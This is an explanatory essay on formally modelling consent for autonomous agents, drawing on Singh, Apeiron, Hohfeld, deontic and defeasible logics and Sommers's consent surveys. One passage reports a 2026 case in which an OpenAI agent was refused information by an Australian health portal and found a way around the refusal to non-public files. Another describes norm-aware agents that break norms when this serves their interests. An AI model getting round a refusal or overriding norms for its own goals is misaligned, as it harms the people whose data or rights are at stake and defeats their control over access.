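# Modelling Consent Formally for Autonomous Agents in Normative Multi-Agent Systems

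## Why would an autonomous agent need to understand consent?

Consent is the act by which one party makes it permissible for another to do something that would otherwise wrong them. Riding off on a neighbour's bicycle, for example, is theft unless the neighbour has agreed to lend it. Philosophers and lawyers have long studied this change. Computer scientists came to it mostly through privacy, where consent usually means a ticked box. Formal models go further by describing consent precisely enough that software can work out whether it needs someone's consent, whom to ask, and whether consent given last month still covers what it is about to do.

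*Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) gives an everyday example. Alice has a software assistant that acts to promote her goals and can share pictures for her on a social app. It is about to post a picture of Alice with her friends. Alice may well have agreed to this already, but the picture also affects her friends' privacy. In Singh's view, the assistant must look after their wellbeing as well as hers, and should make sure that they consent too.

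The assistant is an agent, software that acts for someone. Alice and her friends are principals, the people and organisations for whom agents act. (Singh distinguishes the two terms, but other authors also call humans agents.) A sociotechnical system consists of people and organisations, and the software agents that act for them, interacting under shared norms. The app's users, their agents and the rules they share form one. When people and AI agents work together on tasks, they form a hybrid intelligence system, the setting of Apeiron's (2025) *Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence*. Alice and an assistant that helps her choose and post pictures would be a very small example.

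### Norms, and Singh's five types

A norm is a social or legal rule about what one party must, may or must not do towards another. An obligation requires an action, such as a buyer paying a seller. A prohibition forbids an action. A permission allows one, and logicians distinguish a permission that someone has granted from the mere absence of a prohibition. A normative multi-agent system has several agents and explicit norms for their behaviour, which the agents can follow, break and sometimes change.

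Part of what makes something a norm is that agents can break it. In the opening chapter of Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues' *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), Tina Balke and six co-authors point out that norms exist by a kind of joint agreement, as money and ownership do, so they do not physically hold anyone back. A designer can sometimes make a violation physically impossible, for example by installing a gate that stops anyone from boarding a train without a valid ticket. This works for some prohibitions but badly for obligations, because nobody can directly make an autonomous agent act. The designer can only attach rewards and penalties, and the agent may decide that something else matters more.

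The same chapter uses the case of a priest to distinguish permission from power. His church forbids him to marry a couple of mixed religion unless they promise to raise their children in the faith. If he marries them without the promise, the marriage is valid under the church's rules, but he faces a reprimand. He lacks permission to marry them, but he has the power to change their status by performing a recognised act. A model of consent needs this idea of power because a friend who says "yes, post it" also changes who may do what by saying so.

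Much of the later work on consent takes its vocabulary of norms from Singh's *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* (2013). The practical problem behind it was the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year, $400 million project in which laboratories, teachers and members of the public share underwater vehicles, buoys and datasets. The participants own most of these things themselves and none has authority over the others, so they need rules between peers. Singh gives every norm the same five parts: a subject (the party on whom the norm bears), an object (the party towards whom it holds), a context (the organisation within which it arises), an antecedent (the condition that brings it into force) and a consequent (what the subject does or brings about). A commitment, for example, has the form

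C(debtor, creditor, context, antecedent, consequent).

If Alice has a duty to her friend Ben to remove a photo whenever he asks, that norm is written C(Alice, Ben, app, Ben asks for removal, the photo is gone). This is one of five types of norm.

| Norm | What it does | When it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The subject owes the object the consequent once the antecedent holds | The antecedent holds and the consequent does not | Alice will take the photo down if Ben asks |
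| Authorisation | The object lets the subject bring about the consequent when the antecedent holds | The subject brings it about while the antecedent is false | Alice may post the photo once Ben has seen it |
| Prohibition | The object forbids the subject to bring about the consequent when the antecedent holds | The subject brings it about while the antecedent is true | Alice may not tag Ben while the album is public |
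| Sanction | The object punishes the subject when the antecedent holds | Singh defines no violation for it | The app suspends Alice's account if she tags Ben in a public album |
| Power | The subject can change norms by declaring the change | The subject makes the declaration and nothing changes | Ben can withdraw his agreement by saying so |

One norm can also refer to the state of another. Singh writes vio(c) for the violation of a commitment c, and a second commitment can have vio(c) as its antecedent. For example, if Alice leaves the photo up after Ben has asked her to take it down, the app is committed to Ben to remove it.

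Singh implements authorisations and prohibitions differently. Inside the organisation's own software, an action goes through only if there is an authorisation for it, which is ordinary access control. Outside, the software cannot block actions, so he writes a prohibition and attaches a sanction. The photo app could refuse to publish a picture that Ben has not cleared, but it could not stop Alice from saving the file and posting it somewhere else. In practice, an authorisation can therefore end up as little more than an entry in an access list, which is the view of consent that Apeiron objects to.

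### Agents that can break a norm

If a programmer gives Alice's assistant the instruction "never post a face that is not on the approved list", the assistant will obey, but it has no representation of why the instruction exists, whom it protects or what would follow from breaking it. The normative approach lets the agent reason about the norm itself.

*Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Bassiliades et al., 2013) surveys systems that prevent agents from violating norms and systems that let agents decide whether to comply. ISLANDER is a language for specifying institutions, and agents on its platform, AMELI, can never violate a norm because the platform blocks the attempt. Norm-aware agents, by contrast, consider their goals, the norms and the sanctions before they choose a plan. Such an agent will break a norm and accept the sanction if that serves its overall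 interests, for instance when meeting an obligation would put an important goal out of reach. Conventional agent programming languages gave little support for this kind of deliberation. N-2APL added that support, with explicit norms, sanctions and deadlines.

One of Singh's ocean scenarios suggests why an agent should be able to break rules. Two laboratories agree that neither will publish joint results alone. When a severe algae bloom develops under the surface of the bay, a researcher breaks the agreement by reporting it to the press without waiting for anyone. The organisation reviews the case and absolves her because the breach protected public health. A system that made the breach impossible would have led to a worse outcome.

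Still, the norm-aware agents in the survey weigh a norm against their own interests, which is an uncomfortable ability to want in software that handles other people's consent. If Alice's assistant worked that way, it would post the picture despite Ben's refusal whenever the benefit of posting outweighed the penalty. The hard-coded assistant would treat Ben better. The normative agent has the advantage in cases the programmer did not foresee. For example, it could notice that Ben agreed to have the picture in a private album that has since become public. Whether it then does right by Ben depends on how it weighs that change, which representing the norm does not determine.

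### Singh's case for consent

Much research on responsible AI concerns design and development, such as the statistical fairness of an algorithm or checklists for developers. Singh accepts that this work is valuable, but the social context is largely fixed in its standard examples, such as advice on sentencing or loan applications. He focuses on what he calls responsible autonomy, which concerns how an agent uses its freedom to make decisions at run time, while it acts among people whom its actions affect. A checklist completed before release cannot establish whether Ben minds this particular photograph.

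Singh also criticizes the other popular approach, which tests agents on moral dilemmas such as choosing which group of people a runaway trolley will kill. Following the legal scholar Barbara Fried, he notes that these cases are artificial. A lone individual makes a single decision, the chain from act to outcome is short, and the outcomes are certain in advance. Alice's assistant, by contrast, will make many small decisions with uncertain effects, among people who know one another. It can also ask those people before it acts, which the trolley cases don't allow.

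For Singh, responsible autonomy means promoting one's own values and preferences without violating those of others. Ben exercises his autonomy when he gives or withholds consent, and Alice's assistant recognises that autonomy when it seeks his consent and abides by his answer. Consent therefore marks the boundary between what one party may decide alone and what is for another to decide. Singh adds the general principle that, ideally, any party whom an action harms or might harm must consent to it.

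Taken literally, that principle would require consent too often. A shop that undercuts its rival harms the rival but doesn't need its consent. An assistant that sought agreement from everyone its actions might disadvantage would get very little done. *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2025) states that an agent should not request consent for all of its actions. The paper ties the need for consent to sovereignty, the domain (body, property, information) in which a party's legal or moral rights entitle it to decide. This test is narrower and more usable, but it leaves the difficulty of determining who is entitled to decide what.

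Singh also takes up an older worry from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. John Locke held that a government's authority over a person rests on that person's consent, but he counted merely living in a country as tacit consent. Pitkin replied that this makes consent meaningless, since people who never consented end up under the same laws as those who did. She thought a government's authority should depend on its moral nature instead. A sociotechnical system can have the same problem. Singh wants an agent to consent to its role in the system and so to the system's norms, but this consent protects nobody if opening the app counts as giving it. He raises the problem without solving it. It seems fair to conclude that consent cannot be the only basis for the norms, and that somebody also has to judge whether they are decent.

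Computing has relied on consent since early in the information age, mainly through a doctrine called notice and choice, which goes back to the privacy scholar Alan Westin in 1967. A company discloses what information it will collect or share, then asks the person to agree. The method is cheap and has spread widely, including to software licences that users must accept before opening the product and to websites that ask to track their visitors. Critics say that people cannot foresee how companies will combine and pass on their data, and that they accept the terms because the terms are complicated and not negotiable.

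Singh's deeper complaint is that computing uses consent "uninterpreted", with no way to represent it or reason about it. A specification for a hospital system might contain a proposition named *consent*, which becomes true when the patient agrees and which other rules can test. Nothing in the system connects this proposition to what the patient agreed to or to the rules that her agreement set aside, and renaming it *x* would not change how the software runs.

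He also observes that most writing on consent is about judging past actions, as a court does when it decides whether a violation took place. An agent has to decide before it acts whether to ask for consent and whether the answer covers the action. Singh's paper lists criteria for valid consent and sets out research problems, but it is a vision paper with no formal model or experiment.

### The claim about authorisation

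Apeiron, a doctoral researcher at Utrecht University, made the complaint more specific. She argues that agents in existing representations mainly treat consent as a form of authorisation, and that their autonomy is limited because they do not reason about when they need consent, from whom, or how it affects the social norms already in force. Her main example, which she compares to bookkeeping, is the consent management provider, a service that records what visitors to a website have agreed to and passes the record to the parties that need it.

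Suppose the app in the photo case holds an authorisation for Alice to post picture 12 with Ben's agreement. The assistant can check it before posting that picture, but it does not cover picture 13, which shows Alice's empty garden, or picture 14, where Ben's colleague is visible in the background. Nor does it show whether Ben's usual objection to being tagged still stands. The assistant could treat a missing authorisation as a signal to ask, but if that were its only signal, it would have to ask about the garden as well.

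Two further cases in Apeiron's paper are harder. In one, a person consents to their agent sending meeting invitations and passing that consent on, so that other agents may forward the invitations. One of these agents then invites someone the person does not want there, and it is unclear whether the person has given up the right to decide who attends. In the other, an agent lends one person's car to another under strict conditions, but after the car has gone, extenuating circumstances make those conditions impossible to meet. A stored permission gives the agent little guidance on what to do next. In Apeiron's proposal, a consent instance records a stated goal and what the consent receiver owes in return, as well as the permission.

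Readers can check the claim about what current representations contain by examining each logic and format. The evidence that these representations limit an agent in changing circumstances is weaker. Apeiron's three-page paper supports this point with a single citation, a 2014 article on inferring privacy settings for uploaded images. Her longer paper with colleagues makes a similar point about a system for cookie banners, in which a human writes the rules and the agent cannot adapt them when the norms change. Neither paper measures how much current representations limit an agent. As future work, Apeiron proposes a simulation with pairs of agents in which both use her representation, both use a current one, or each uses a different one. Some of these limits may also not be defects, since some designers will want an agent that does only what somebody has explicitly allowed.

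A model of consent would not by itself have prevented a recent case of unauthorised access by an AI agent. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* recounts that the agent requested the information, was refused and found a way around the refusal to files that were not public. The refusal was enough for the agent to detect that consent was missing, without a richer formalism. But the agent also needed a disposition to stop when refused, which a representation of consent does not provide.

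## What makes consent valid, and what does it change?

When Ben validly agrees that Alice may post a photo of him, he releases her from a duty she owed him. The legal theorist Heidi Hurd wrote in 1996 that consent turns "a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake". In *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, Ichikawa (2022) summarises the usual philosophical account, on which to consent is to give permission or waive a right.

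The release covers only what Alice owed Ben, not what she owes Carol, who is standing next to him in the picture. It also doesn't make posting the photo wise or kind. If the photo shows Ben asleep at his desk, a good friend might leave it out of the album even after he has said yes. Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, points out that a lack of consent normally makes an action impermissible, but that a large enough benefit to someone can justify acting anyway.

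Apeiron and colleagues' model draws on the work of the philosopher Neil Manson, who calls his account of consent "reason-changing". Ben's right over his image gives Alice a reason not to post the photo. His consent removes that reason, but it doesn't give her a reason to post it. An assistant that treated consent as a reason to post would publish every picture Ben had cleared.

### A thought, an act or both

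Philosophers disagree about what Ben has to do to consent. On the mental account, consent happens entirely in his mind. Hurd describes it as an intention that the act take place, while the legal philosopher Larry Alexander describes it as an intention to forgo any complaint about the act. Both agree that Ben's words are only evidence of his consent. This account is attractive because it leaves the decision about who may cross a person's boundaries entirely to that person's will.

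Alexander argues that a person can consent by a private decision, because a person can give up property by one. In his example, Jane leaves a troublesome lawn mower in her driveway and decides never to claim it again. Jim takes it, believing that it is still hers. According to Alexander, Jim has attempted theft but isn't a thief, because Jane's decision had already ended her ownership.

Dougherty replies with the hardest case for the mental account. Harriet leaves her scarf at Ian's party and he messages her about it. She decides it isn't worth the trip and gives it up without telling anyone. Later she changes her mind and asks Ian when she can collect it. Surely the scarf is still hers to claim. If her private decision had ended her ownership, she would now be asking Ian for a gift. Dougherty concludes that abandonment requires some outward sign, which could simply be leaving the scarf unclaimed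 for long enough.

Singh has a more general objection, that the mental account doesn't explain how a private choice gives somebody else the power to act.

Dougherty holds that consent always requires public behaviour, and that when the stakes are high the behaviour must be communication. Smith (2024), in *Does morally valid consent require communication?*, sets out Dougherty's 2015 argument for this view. If Alice posts a photo against Ben's wishes, he should be able to confront her and expect her to make it up to him. For that, they need a common belief about whether he consented. Each must believe that he did not, and that the other believes this too. Such a belief can come from public behaviour but not from private thoughts.

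The difficult case for this account is a willing person who stays silent. Dougherty describes a shy couple who both want to sleep together and do so without either of them indicating it. He accepts that his view makes this non-consensual, but he separates whether an act is permissible from how bad it is. Sex without expressed consent is wrong, but sex against someone's will is far worse. He also concedes that the absence of mental consent distinguishes the most serious sexual offences. Singh adds that a purely communicative account has trouble with mistakes, such as pressing "agree" when one meant "cancel".

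The hybrid account, which Apeiron and colleagues adopt and attribute to the political theorist Robert Goodin, requires both a mental act and an outward one. They also take from him the idea that consent given by an outward act can be changed or withdrawn only by another outward act. So a parent who lets a child drive the car and then goes to sleep is still consenting, although the parent is no longer thinking about it.

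Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, describe Dougherty as requiring both an attitude and its communication, which would make him a hybrid theorist too. Their actual disagreement with him is about whether consent requires an outward act.

### Cases that an agent might face

Apeiron and colleagues take a test case from Manson. A traveller privately decides to abandon a suitcase and leaves it at an airport, where somebody takes it without asking. On the mental account, the taker has stolen nothing but may still be culpable for taking what looked like someone else's property. On Dougherty's account, the taker's culpability depends on whether the owner had already shown that they had given the suitcase up, either by doing something or by leaving it unclaimed for long enough. A robot clearing the terminal could not tell this suitcase from a forgotten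 one, so it should leave both for the lost property office.

The suitcase is an imperfect test of consent, because abandoning something gives up ownership for good and lets anyone take it, whereas a person who consents keeps the right and lets a particular party do a particular thing. Dougherty also warns against drawing conclusions about bodies from rules about belongings. Each society may settle by convention what counts as consent to use property, but he doubts that sexual rights depend much on convention. This is a problem for a model that treats body, property and information as resources of the same kind.

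Insincere consent causes more trouble for the hybrid account. Suppose Ben says "fine, post it" to end an argument, while privately objecting. If consent requires both halves, he hasn't consented, and neither Alice nor her assistant can find out. Apeiron and colleagues avoid this result by letting the outward act suffice in their model and holding the parties only to norms they have stated. This is sensible for software because nobody could rely on a yes that a hidden reservation might cancel. But it means that behaviour determines whether consent exists in their model, despite its hybrid foundation.

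The opposite problem arises when someone is willing but never says so. The legal scholar Kimberly Ferzan imagines that Jane is willing to let Jim use her pool, but he doesn't know it. Using it without asking would be disrespectful, but Ferzan doubts that it would be the same wrong as using it when Jane was unwilling. In a variant by Alexander and colleagues, Jane asks Ken to invite Jim to her pool party, but Ken tells Jim that he isn't welcome, and Jim comes anyway. Dougherty can agree that Jane consented, because asking Ken was public behaviour and the stakes were low. If Ken were a faulty software assistant, Jim's records would show a refusal even though Jane had said yes.

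Alexander's distinction between wrongdoing and culpability helps with all of these cases. As Singh reports it, a person does wrong by causing harm without the true mental consent of someone whose consent was necessary, and is culpable for acting without believing that the consent exists. If Ben is secretly happy about the photo but Alice thinks he objects and posts it anyway, she is culpable but hasn't wronged him. If he said yes insincerely and she believed him, she has wronged him without being culpable.

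An agent cannot guarantee that it never does wrong in Alexander's sense, because it cannot read minds. But its designers can make sure that it acts only on good evidence of consent and keeps that evidence, so that people can later judge who was at fault.

They can do this without choosing between the accounts. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Why communication is needed for consent* (2016) makes a similar point about the "affirmative consent" rules of American universities, which require a clear expression of consent before any sexual contact. These rules match what morality already requires if consent requires communication, but go beyond it as a precaution if consent is a mental state. A designer who holds the mental account could still require an expressed yes as a precaution, though this would lead to some unnecessary questions.

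### Singh's nine criteria

Ben can say yes without giving valid consent, for instance if he is under threat. Singh lists nine criteria for valid consent and groups them using a theory by the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In this theory, anyone who communicates makes three claims at once: that something is true (objective), that the speaker has the appropriate beliefs and intentions (subjective), and that the communication is justified in its social context (practical). Singh thinks the dispute between mental and communicative accounts comes from mixing up these standards. Granting consent is a social act under the objective standard and an intention under the subjective one.

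He does not discuss which criteria software could observe. The right-hand column gives a rough assessment.

| Group | Criterion | What it requires | Could software observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Visibility | The giver expresses consent observably | Yes, as a message, signature or click |
| Objective | Free will | Nobody coerces the giver | Rarely. A threat may appear in a message, but not if someone made it in person |
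| Subjective | Truth | The giver's beliefs are true and complete | Partly. It can record what the giver read or heard, but not what they believed |
| Subjective | Capacity | The giver is mentally fit | Rarely. A drunk person's click looks like a sober one |
| Subjective | Cognition | The giver has the right beliefs and intentions | Not directly, though it can ask questions to test understanding |
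| Subjective | Attention | The giver is using their mental faculties | Only through weak signs, such as time spent on a page |
| Practical | Statutes | The giver meets legal criteria such as age | Yes, if it has reliable records |
| Practical | Power | The receiver does not subjugate the giver | Partly. It may know that the receiver is the giver's boss, but not whether the boss exploits this |
| Practical | Honesty | The receiver does not mislead the giver | Sometimes, if it works for the receiver and knows the receiver's real purpose |

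Visibility and statutes are the only conditions we can be fairly confident an agent could check. Free will is grouped with the objective conditions, but that doesn't make it easy to detect. Honesty is hard to check because the agent best placed to notice a lie works for the liar.

The truth and honesty criteria overlap. A buyer's consent fails both if the seller hides termites, but only the truth criterion if the seller doesn't know about them either. In his discussion, Singh requires that the giver's pertinent beliefs be true and include the relevant facts. This is more moderate than a literal reading of the truth criterion, which would invalidate almost all consent because nobody's beliefs are "complete". Somebody still has to decide which facts are relevant, and Singh gives no threshold for that or for any other criterion.

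### Does a lie cancel consent?

Most philosophers and much of the law would say that a lie invalidates consent if it concerns something that mattered to the decision. A person who chooses on the basis of a lie isn't really exercising her autonomy, because she doesn't know what she is choosing. In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), Sommers tested whether ordinary Americans agree.

Her participants, recruited online, read a short story in which one person will agree to something only on a certain condition. The other person knows this and lies about meeting the condition, and the first person agrees. In one story, Ellen refuses to sleep with married men, and Frank falsely tells her that he is single. Participants rated whether the deceived person had consented on a scale from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("Very much"). Most average ratings were well above the midpoint.

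| Subject of the lie | Participants | Mean consent rating |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a sexual partner is married | 100 | 77 |
| Whether insurance covers elective ankle surgery | 97 | 67 |
| What the police are searching for | 58 | 82 |
| The purpose of a research study | 51 | 73 |
| Termites in a house for sale | 48 | 73 |
| A sexual partner's HIV status, where the virus is then transmitted | 52 | 49 |

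In Ellen's case, 32% of participants gave the maximum rating and only 12% gave a rating below 50. They still judged Frank harshly, rating his behaviour 85 out of 100 for wrongness and him 13 for likeability. Sommers then gave five of the stories, one from each area of life, to a nationally representative sample of 252 people. Most of them also judged that there was consent, with no significant difference between the areas.

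Sommers tested whether participants only meant that the person had said yes. The test compared a lie about being married with a threat to reveal an embarrassing secret, which an earlier group had rated as about equally wrong. Both led to a yes, but the average consent rating was 76 for the lie and 31 for the threat. In another experiment, participants saw less consent when a man had got a woman very drunk than when he had lied to her. So participants did have a standard for valid consent, but they tolerated lies much more than pressure or incapacity.

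The result was weaker in another surgical story. A patient, Sophia, wants a bunion removed only if her insurance will pay. In one version the surgeon falsely tells her it will, and she agrees; in the other he tells her it won't, and she refuses. In both, he removes the bunion while she is under anaesthetic for a different procedure. The average consent rating was 42 after the lie and 8 after the refusal. Participants also thought the surgeon deserved less punishment for operating when he had lied than when she had refused, so her agreement made some difference even though she was deceived. But 42 is below the midpoint, and 60% of those who read the version with the lie said that as jurors they would find that he had committed battery, so these results don't show that people simply accept deceived agreement as consent.

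Some lies lowered participants' consent ratings more than others. When a man got into bed with his twin brother's girlfriend and let her think he was his brother, the average rating was only 26. Sommers's last experiment, with 604 participants, examined what makes such lies different. In one story, Brett volunteers for a demonstration examination because he wants medical students to learn something. The professor lies to him either about whether they will learn anything, which matters a great deal to Brett, or about which part of his body the professor will examine, which matters less. Participants saw less consent when the lie was about the body part. They seemed to give more weight to whether the lie changed the kind of act than to what Brett cared about.

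In four studies of contracts formed through fraud, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019, *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*) found that fine print consumers had never read still affected them after they discovered the deception. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022, *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*) found that laypeople are less likely to judge consent to sex, medical treatment or police entry valid when the person giving it lacks the capacity to decide for themselves. Sommers is an author of both papers, so neither is an independent replication. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023) questions the explanation that some lies go to the "essence" of an act. Testing that explanation requires a measure of essence that doesn't already rely on people's ideas about consent.

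These results matter for Apeiron and colleagues, who want their model to express consent "from a human perspective". Their model has to handle a consent receiver whose stated goal differs from its real one, much as in the police story. Officers tell Johnny that they are looking for drugs when they are really looking for guns, and he would have refused if he had known. Participants gave this search one of the highest consent ratings in the study. A system that learned what consent means from such answers would probably accept consent given for a false purpose.

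Sommers herself warns that surveys show what people think, not what is right. She also objects that the lay standard is the same for everyone, whereas the point of consent is to let people decide for themselves what matters. That objection is especially strong for an agent representing one person, whose conditions for consenting may be unusual. An agent could use survey data to predict how people will react, but it should apply the stricter standard when deciding whether it has permission.

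### What consent cannot license

Even informed and voluntary consent may have no effect if the person giving it has no power to agree to the act. A person cannot validly agree to become someone's slave, for example. Singh takes the term "consentability" from the title of a 2019 book by the legal scholar Nancy Kim. He uses it for the power that a sociotechnical system gives its participants over the kinds of consent they can issue. A photo app might let Ben agree to have his portrait published but not his passport.

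An agent should check whether anyone can validly consent to something before asking for consent to it, because the request itself can do harm. Sommers suggests that victims of deception may fail to complain because they wrongly believe they have waived their rights. Someone who has pressed "agree" to something nobody can validly consent to could easily make the same mistake.

Singh also asks whether consent is right when it comes from someone desperate. A tenant who lets a landlord track her phone because she can find no other flat may be a sober adult who understood what she agreed to. Singh hopes that the practical criteria, together with judges' discretion where the law is unclear, could help with such cases. A software agent has no such discretion unless its designers build it in. They could instead rule out phone tracking as a condition of tenancy, but that would also take the choice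 away from a tenant who would gladly accept tracking for a lower rent.

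## Can logics of permission and power express consent?

Maya owns a walled garden. On Friday she tells her neighbour Leo he can come in for a party on Saturday evening, as long as he leaves by midnight. Until she says this, Leo owes it to her to stay out. Afterwards he doesn't, though everyone else still does. She can change her mind, and if Leo lied to her about the party, her consent may not count.

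Logicians have written formulas for permission since the 1950s, but mostly with laws and regulations in mind. Each formalism below captures only part of Maya's invitation.

### Permission as the absence of a prohibition

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Its standard version, which grew out of work that Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951, has one basic operator. O(a) means that a is obligatory. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, so O(¬enter), with ¬ for "not", means that entering is forbidden. Permission is the absence of a prohibition:

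P(a) = ¬O(¬a)

Maya's invitation becomes P(enter). A programmer could replace "enter" with "Leo enters" to include Leo, but the formula would still have no place for the garden's owner. P(enter) is either true or false, and nothing in the logic represents an event such as what Maya did on Friday.

A worse problem appears when the garden also has a "no entry" sign. An agent records the sign as O(¬enter) and the invitation as ¬O(¬enter), which contradict each other. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the agent could derive any obligation for Leo, even one unrelated to the garden. The programmer could rewrite the ban as "nobody may enter unless Maya has invited them", but somebody would have to change it again for every new exception, such as the gas engineer or a child fetching a ball.

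*Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) rejects the standard definition because many permissions are exceptions to a ban that stays in force. Its example is a building site sign that bars everyone except authorised personnel. The paper distinguishes weak permission, where no rule prohibits the act, from strong permission, where the rules explicitly permit it. Leo has weak permission to whistle on the pavement and strong permission to enter the garden. An agent that handles consent needs strong permission, because a missing ban may only mean that nobody wrote one.

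The word "or" also causes problems, as Shi (2024) explains in a review of older work in *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems*. If Leo may enter, the standard logic lets an agent infer that he may enter or dig up the roses, because "Leo enters" entails "Leo enters or digs up the roses". If Maya tells Leo he can sit on the lawn or the terrace, he will assume he can choose, but the logic doesn't let an agent infer that he may sit on the lawn.

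Johan van Benthem proposed a stricter definition in 1979, under which an action is permitted if every way of doing it meets all the norms. This lets Leo choose his seat, but permission to enter would also cover entering with a chainsaw, since that is one way of entering. So either it is false that Leo may enter, or Maya has permitted far too much. This is probably a bigger problem for consent than for legislation, because people give consent in loose terms and expect the other party to work out what they obviously didn't mean.

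### Permission as an exception

Defeasible logic removes the contradiction by letting some rules override others. Its rules hold by default, and a priority order settles conflicts between them. In Governatori and colleagues' notation, the garden needs two rules and a ranking:

```
r1:          ⇒O  ¬Enter
r2: Invited  ⇒P  Enter
r2 > r1
```

The first rule makes staying out obligatory. The second permits entry to someone with an invitation, and the last line ranks it above the ban. If Maya invites Leo, the agent concludes that he may enter. If she doesn't, the ban applies without having been rewritten. Governatori and colleagues model an Australian consumer credit law in the same way, with a ban on credit activities and a stronger rule that permits them for licence holders.

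They also explain why the exception can't be an ordinary obligation. Suppose one rule forbids U-turns at traffic lights and another requires them where there is a "U-turn permitted" sign. If the second rule overrides the first, every driver who sees the sign must make a U-turn. Maya's invitation would likewise oblige Leo to attend. One remedy is a defeater, a rule that can block a conclusion but can't establish one. A defeater stops the agent from deriving that Leo must stay out, without obliging him to come in. This is close to Manson's view that consent removes a reason against an act without supplying a reason for it.

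In another of their examples, one rule forbids vehicles to enter a park, another requires them to enter in an emergency, and nobody has ranked the two. The logic is cautious, so neither conclusion follows. Entering is then weakly permitted, because the agent can't prove that it is forbidden. The same would happen in the garden if nobody had ranked Maya's invitation against the ban. A robot that treated weak permission as sufficient for entry would then enter the garden because its records conflicted.

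Governatori and colleagues let rules list fallbacks in order. A permission can let Leo use the lawn or, if another rule forbids that, the terrace, which could save an agent from asking Maya again. An obligation can require a customer to pay within seven days or else pay 5% interest, and a customer who pays the interest still counts as complying with the contract. That is reasonable for late invoices, but not for the garden rule. "Stay out, or else apologise" would class Leo as compliant if he trespassed and apologised, although he would still have wronged Maya.

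Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, give each rule a list of facts that would stop it from applying. The list for the ban would include "Maya has invited Leo". When norms conflict, their credulous reasoner builds several consistent sets of conclusions and accepts whatever appears in at least one. They argue that a sceptical reasoner would discard too many genuine obligations. But when somebody else's garden is at stake, scepticism about permissions looks safer, provided that the agent doesn't then fall back on weak permission.

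Defeasible logic is also fast. Governatori and colleagues prove that the time needed to compute all its conclusions grows linearly with the size of the rule set. But `Invited` is a bare proposition, so nothing connects it to who invited whom, or to what. Singh found the same weakness in the hospital system's *consent*.

### Permissions that limit later prohibitions

Input/output logic treats a norm as a pair rather than as a formula that is true or false. The input describes a situation, and the output states what the norm requires or permits in it, so Maya's permission could be the pair (Saturday evening, enter). *Obligations and permissions on selfextensional logics* (De Domenico, Farjami and colleagues, 2024) uses the framework's three established kinds of permission and adds a fourth. Two of the established kinds are negative permission, which is the same as weak permission, and positive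 static permission, which covers whatever follows from an explicit permission together with the obligations in force.

Dynamic permission limits what lawmakers can ban without making the rules inconsistent. An action is dynamically permitted if a new ban on it would lead the system to forbid something that it already explicitly permits. Suppose Maya has permitted Leo to go through the gate and join the party, and the residents' committee proposes to ban all use of the gate on Saturdays. The ban would forbid Leo from going through the gate to join the party, which Maya has explicitly permitted, so going through the gate is dynamically permitted.

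This idea suits a constitution, where explicit liberties restrict later laws, but it fits consent badly. When Maya tells Leo on Saturday that she has changed her mind, she is issuing a later prohibition. Her earlier yes mustn't block that prohibition, or a noise curfew from the city council, whose authority she can't waive. It should block only later prohibitions from people with less say over the garden than she has, such as the gardener who tells Leo to leave. To distinguish these cases, a logic has to represent who issued each norm, which a plain pair of input and output doesn't do.

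De Domenico and colleagues don't address this problem, but they show that the definitions work on top of many logics besides the classical one. Some of these logics tolerate inconsistency, so an agent holding both a ban and a permission wouldn't be able to derive every statement from the two.

### Who owes what to whom

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld supplied the missing names early in the twentieth century. He thought that lawyers used "right" for several different things, which he analysed as relations between two parties. His example in the extract *Hohfeld on Rights* is much like Maya's garden. If X has a right that Y stay off X's land, then Y has a duty towards X to stay off it. The right and the duty are the same relation described from each party's side, and Hohfeld suggests "claim" as a more precise word for this kind of right.

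His eight terms form four pairs.

| Maya's side | Leo's side | In the garden |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Duty | Before Friday, Leo must stay out and owes this to Maya |
| No-claim | Privilege | After Maya agrees, Leo may enter and she can't complain that he did |
| Power | Liability | Maya can release Leo from his duty, and his position changes if she does |
| Immunity | Disability | Leo can't release himself |

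Consent is then the use of a power to turn a duty into a privilege. The change affects only Maya and Leo.

Singh, who cites Hohfeld, also describes consent as the exercise of a normative power, but he adds that it confers powers on the recipient. In the garden example, Leo needs only a privilege, since he may walk in but hasn't gained the power to change other people's rights. If Maya had also said "bring whoever you like", he would have the power to permit others to enter.

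The scheme shows clearly what Leo did not get. His privilege gives him no claim that Maya keep the gate unlocked, so she violates no duty if she locks it and goes out. If he needs to rely on the gate being open, he needs a promise as well as permission. He also has no immunity against Maya withdrawing her permission. In common law, a bare licence to enter someone's land is normally revocable and the holder can't pass it on, whereas a contract to hire the garden for the evening might protect him.

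*Consent, its modalities, dynamics and record-keeping*, which covers consent to the use of personal data, treats consent as a legal power to grant, refuse or end a permission. Refusal differs from the other two because, in Hohfeld's terms, it changes nothing. Leo had a duty to stay out before he asked, and he still has it after Maya says no. An agent should still record the refusal, since otherwise it can't distinguish an owner who hasn't been asked from one who has said no and doesn't want to be asked again.

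### The act that changes the norms

Hohfeld's concept of power has proved harder to formalise than his concepts of claim and duty, because the logic has to represent a change from one set of norms to another.

The logicians Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot built their account on the observation that, within an institution, doing one thing can count as doing another. Raising a hand counts as bidding at an auction, and signing a form counts as buying a house. In their style of notation, with E for "brings about", Maya's power looks like this:

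E_Maya(Maya says yes) ⇒_s E_Maya(Leo may enter)

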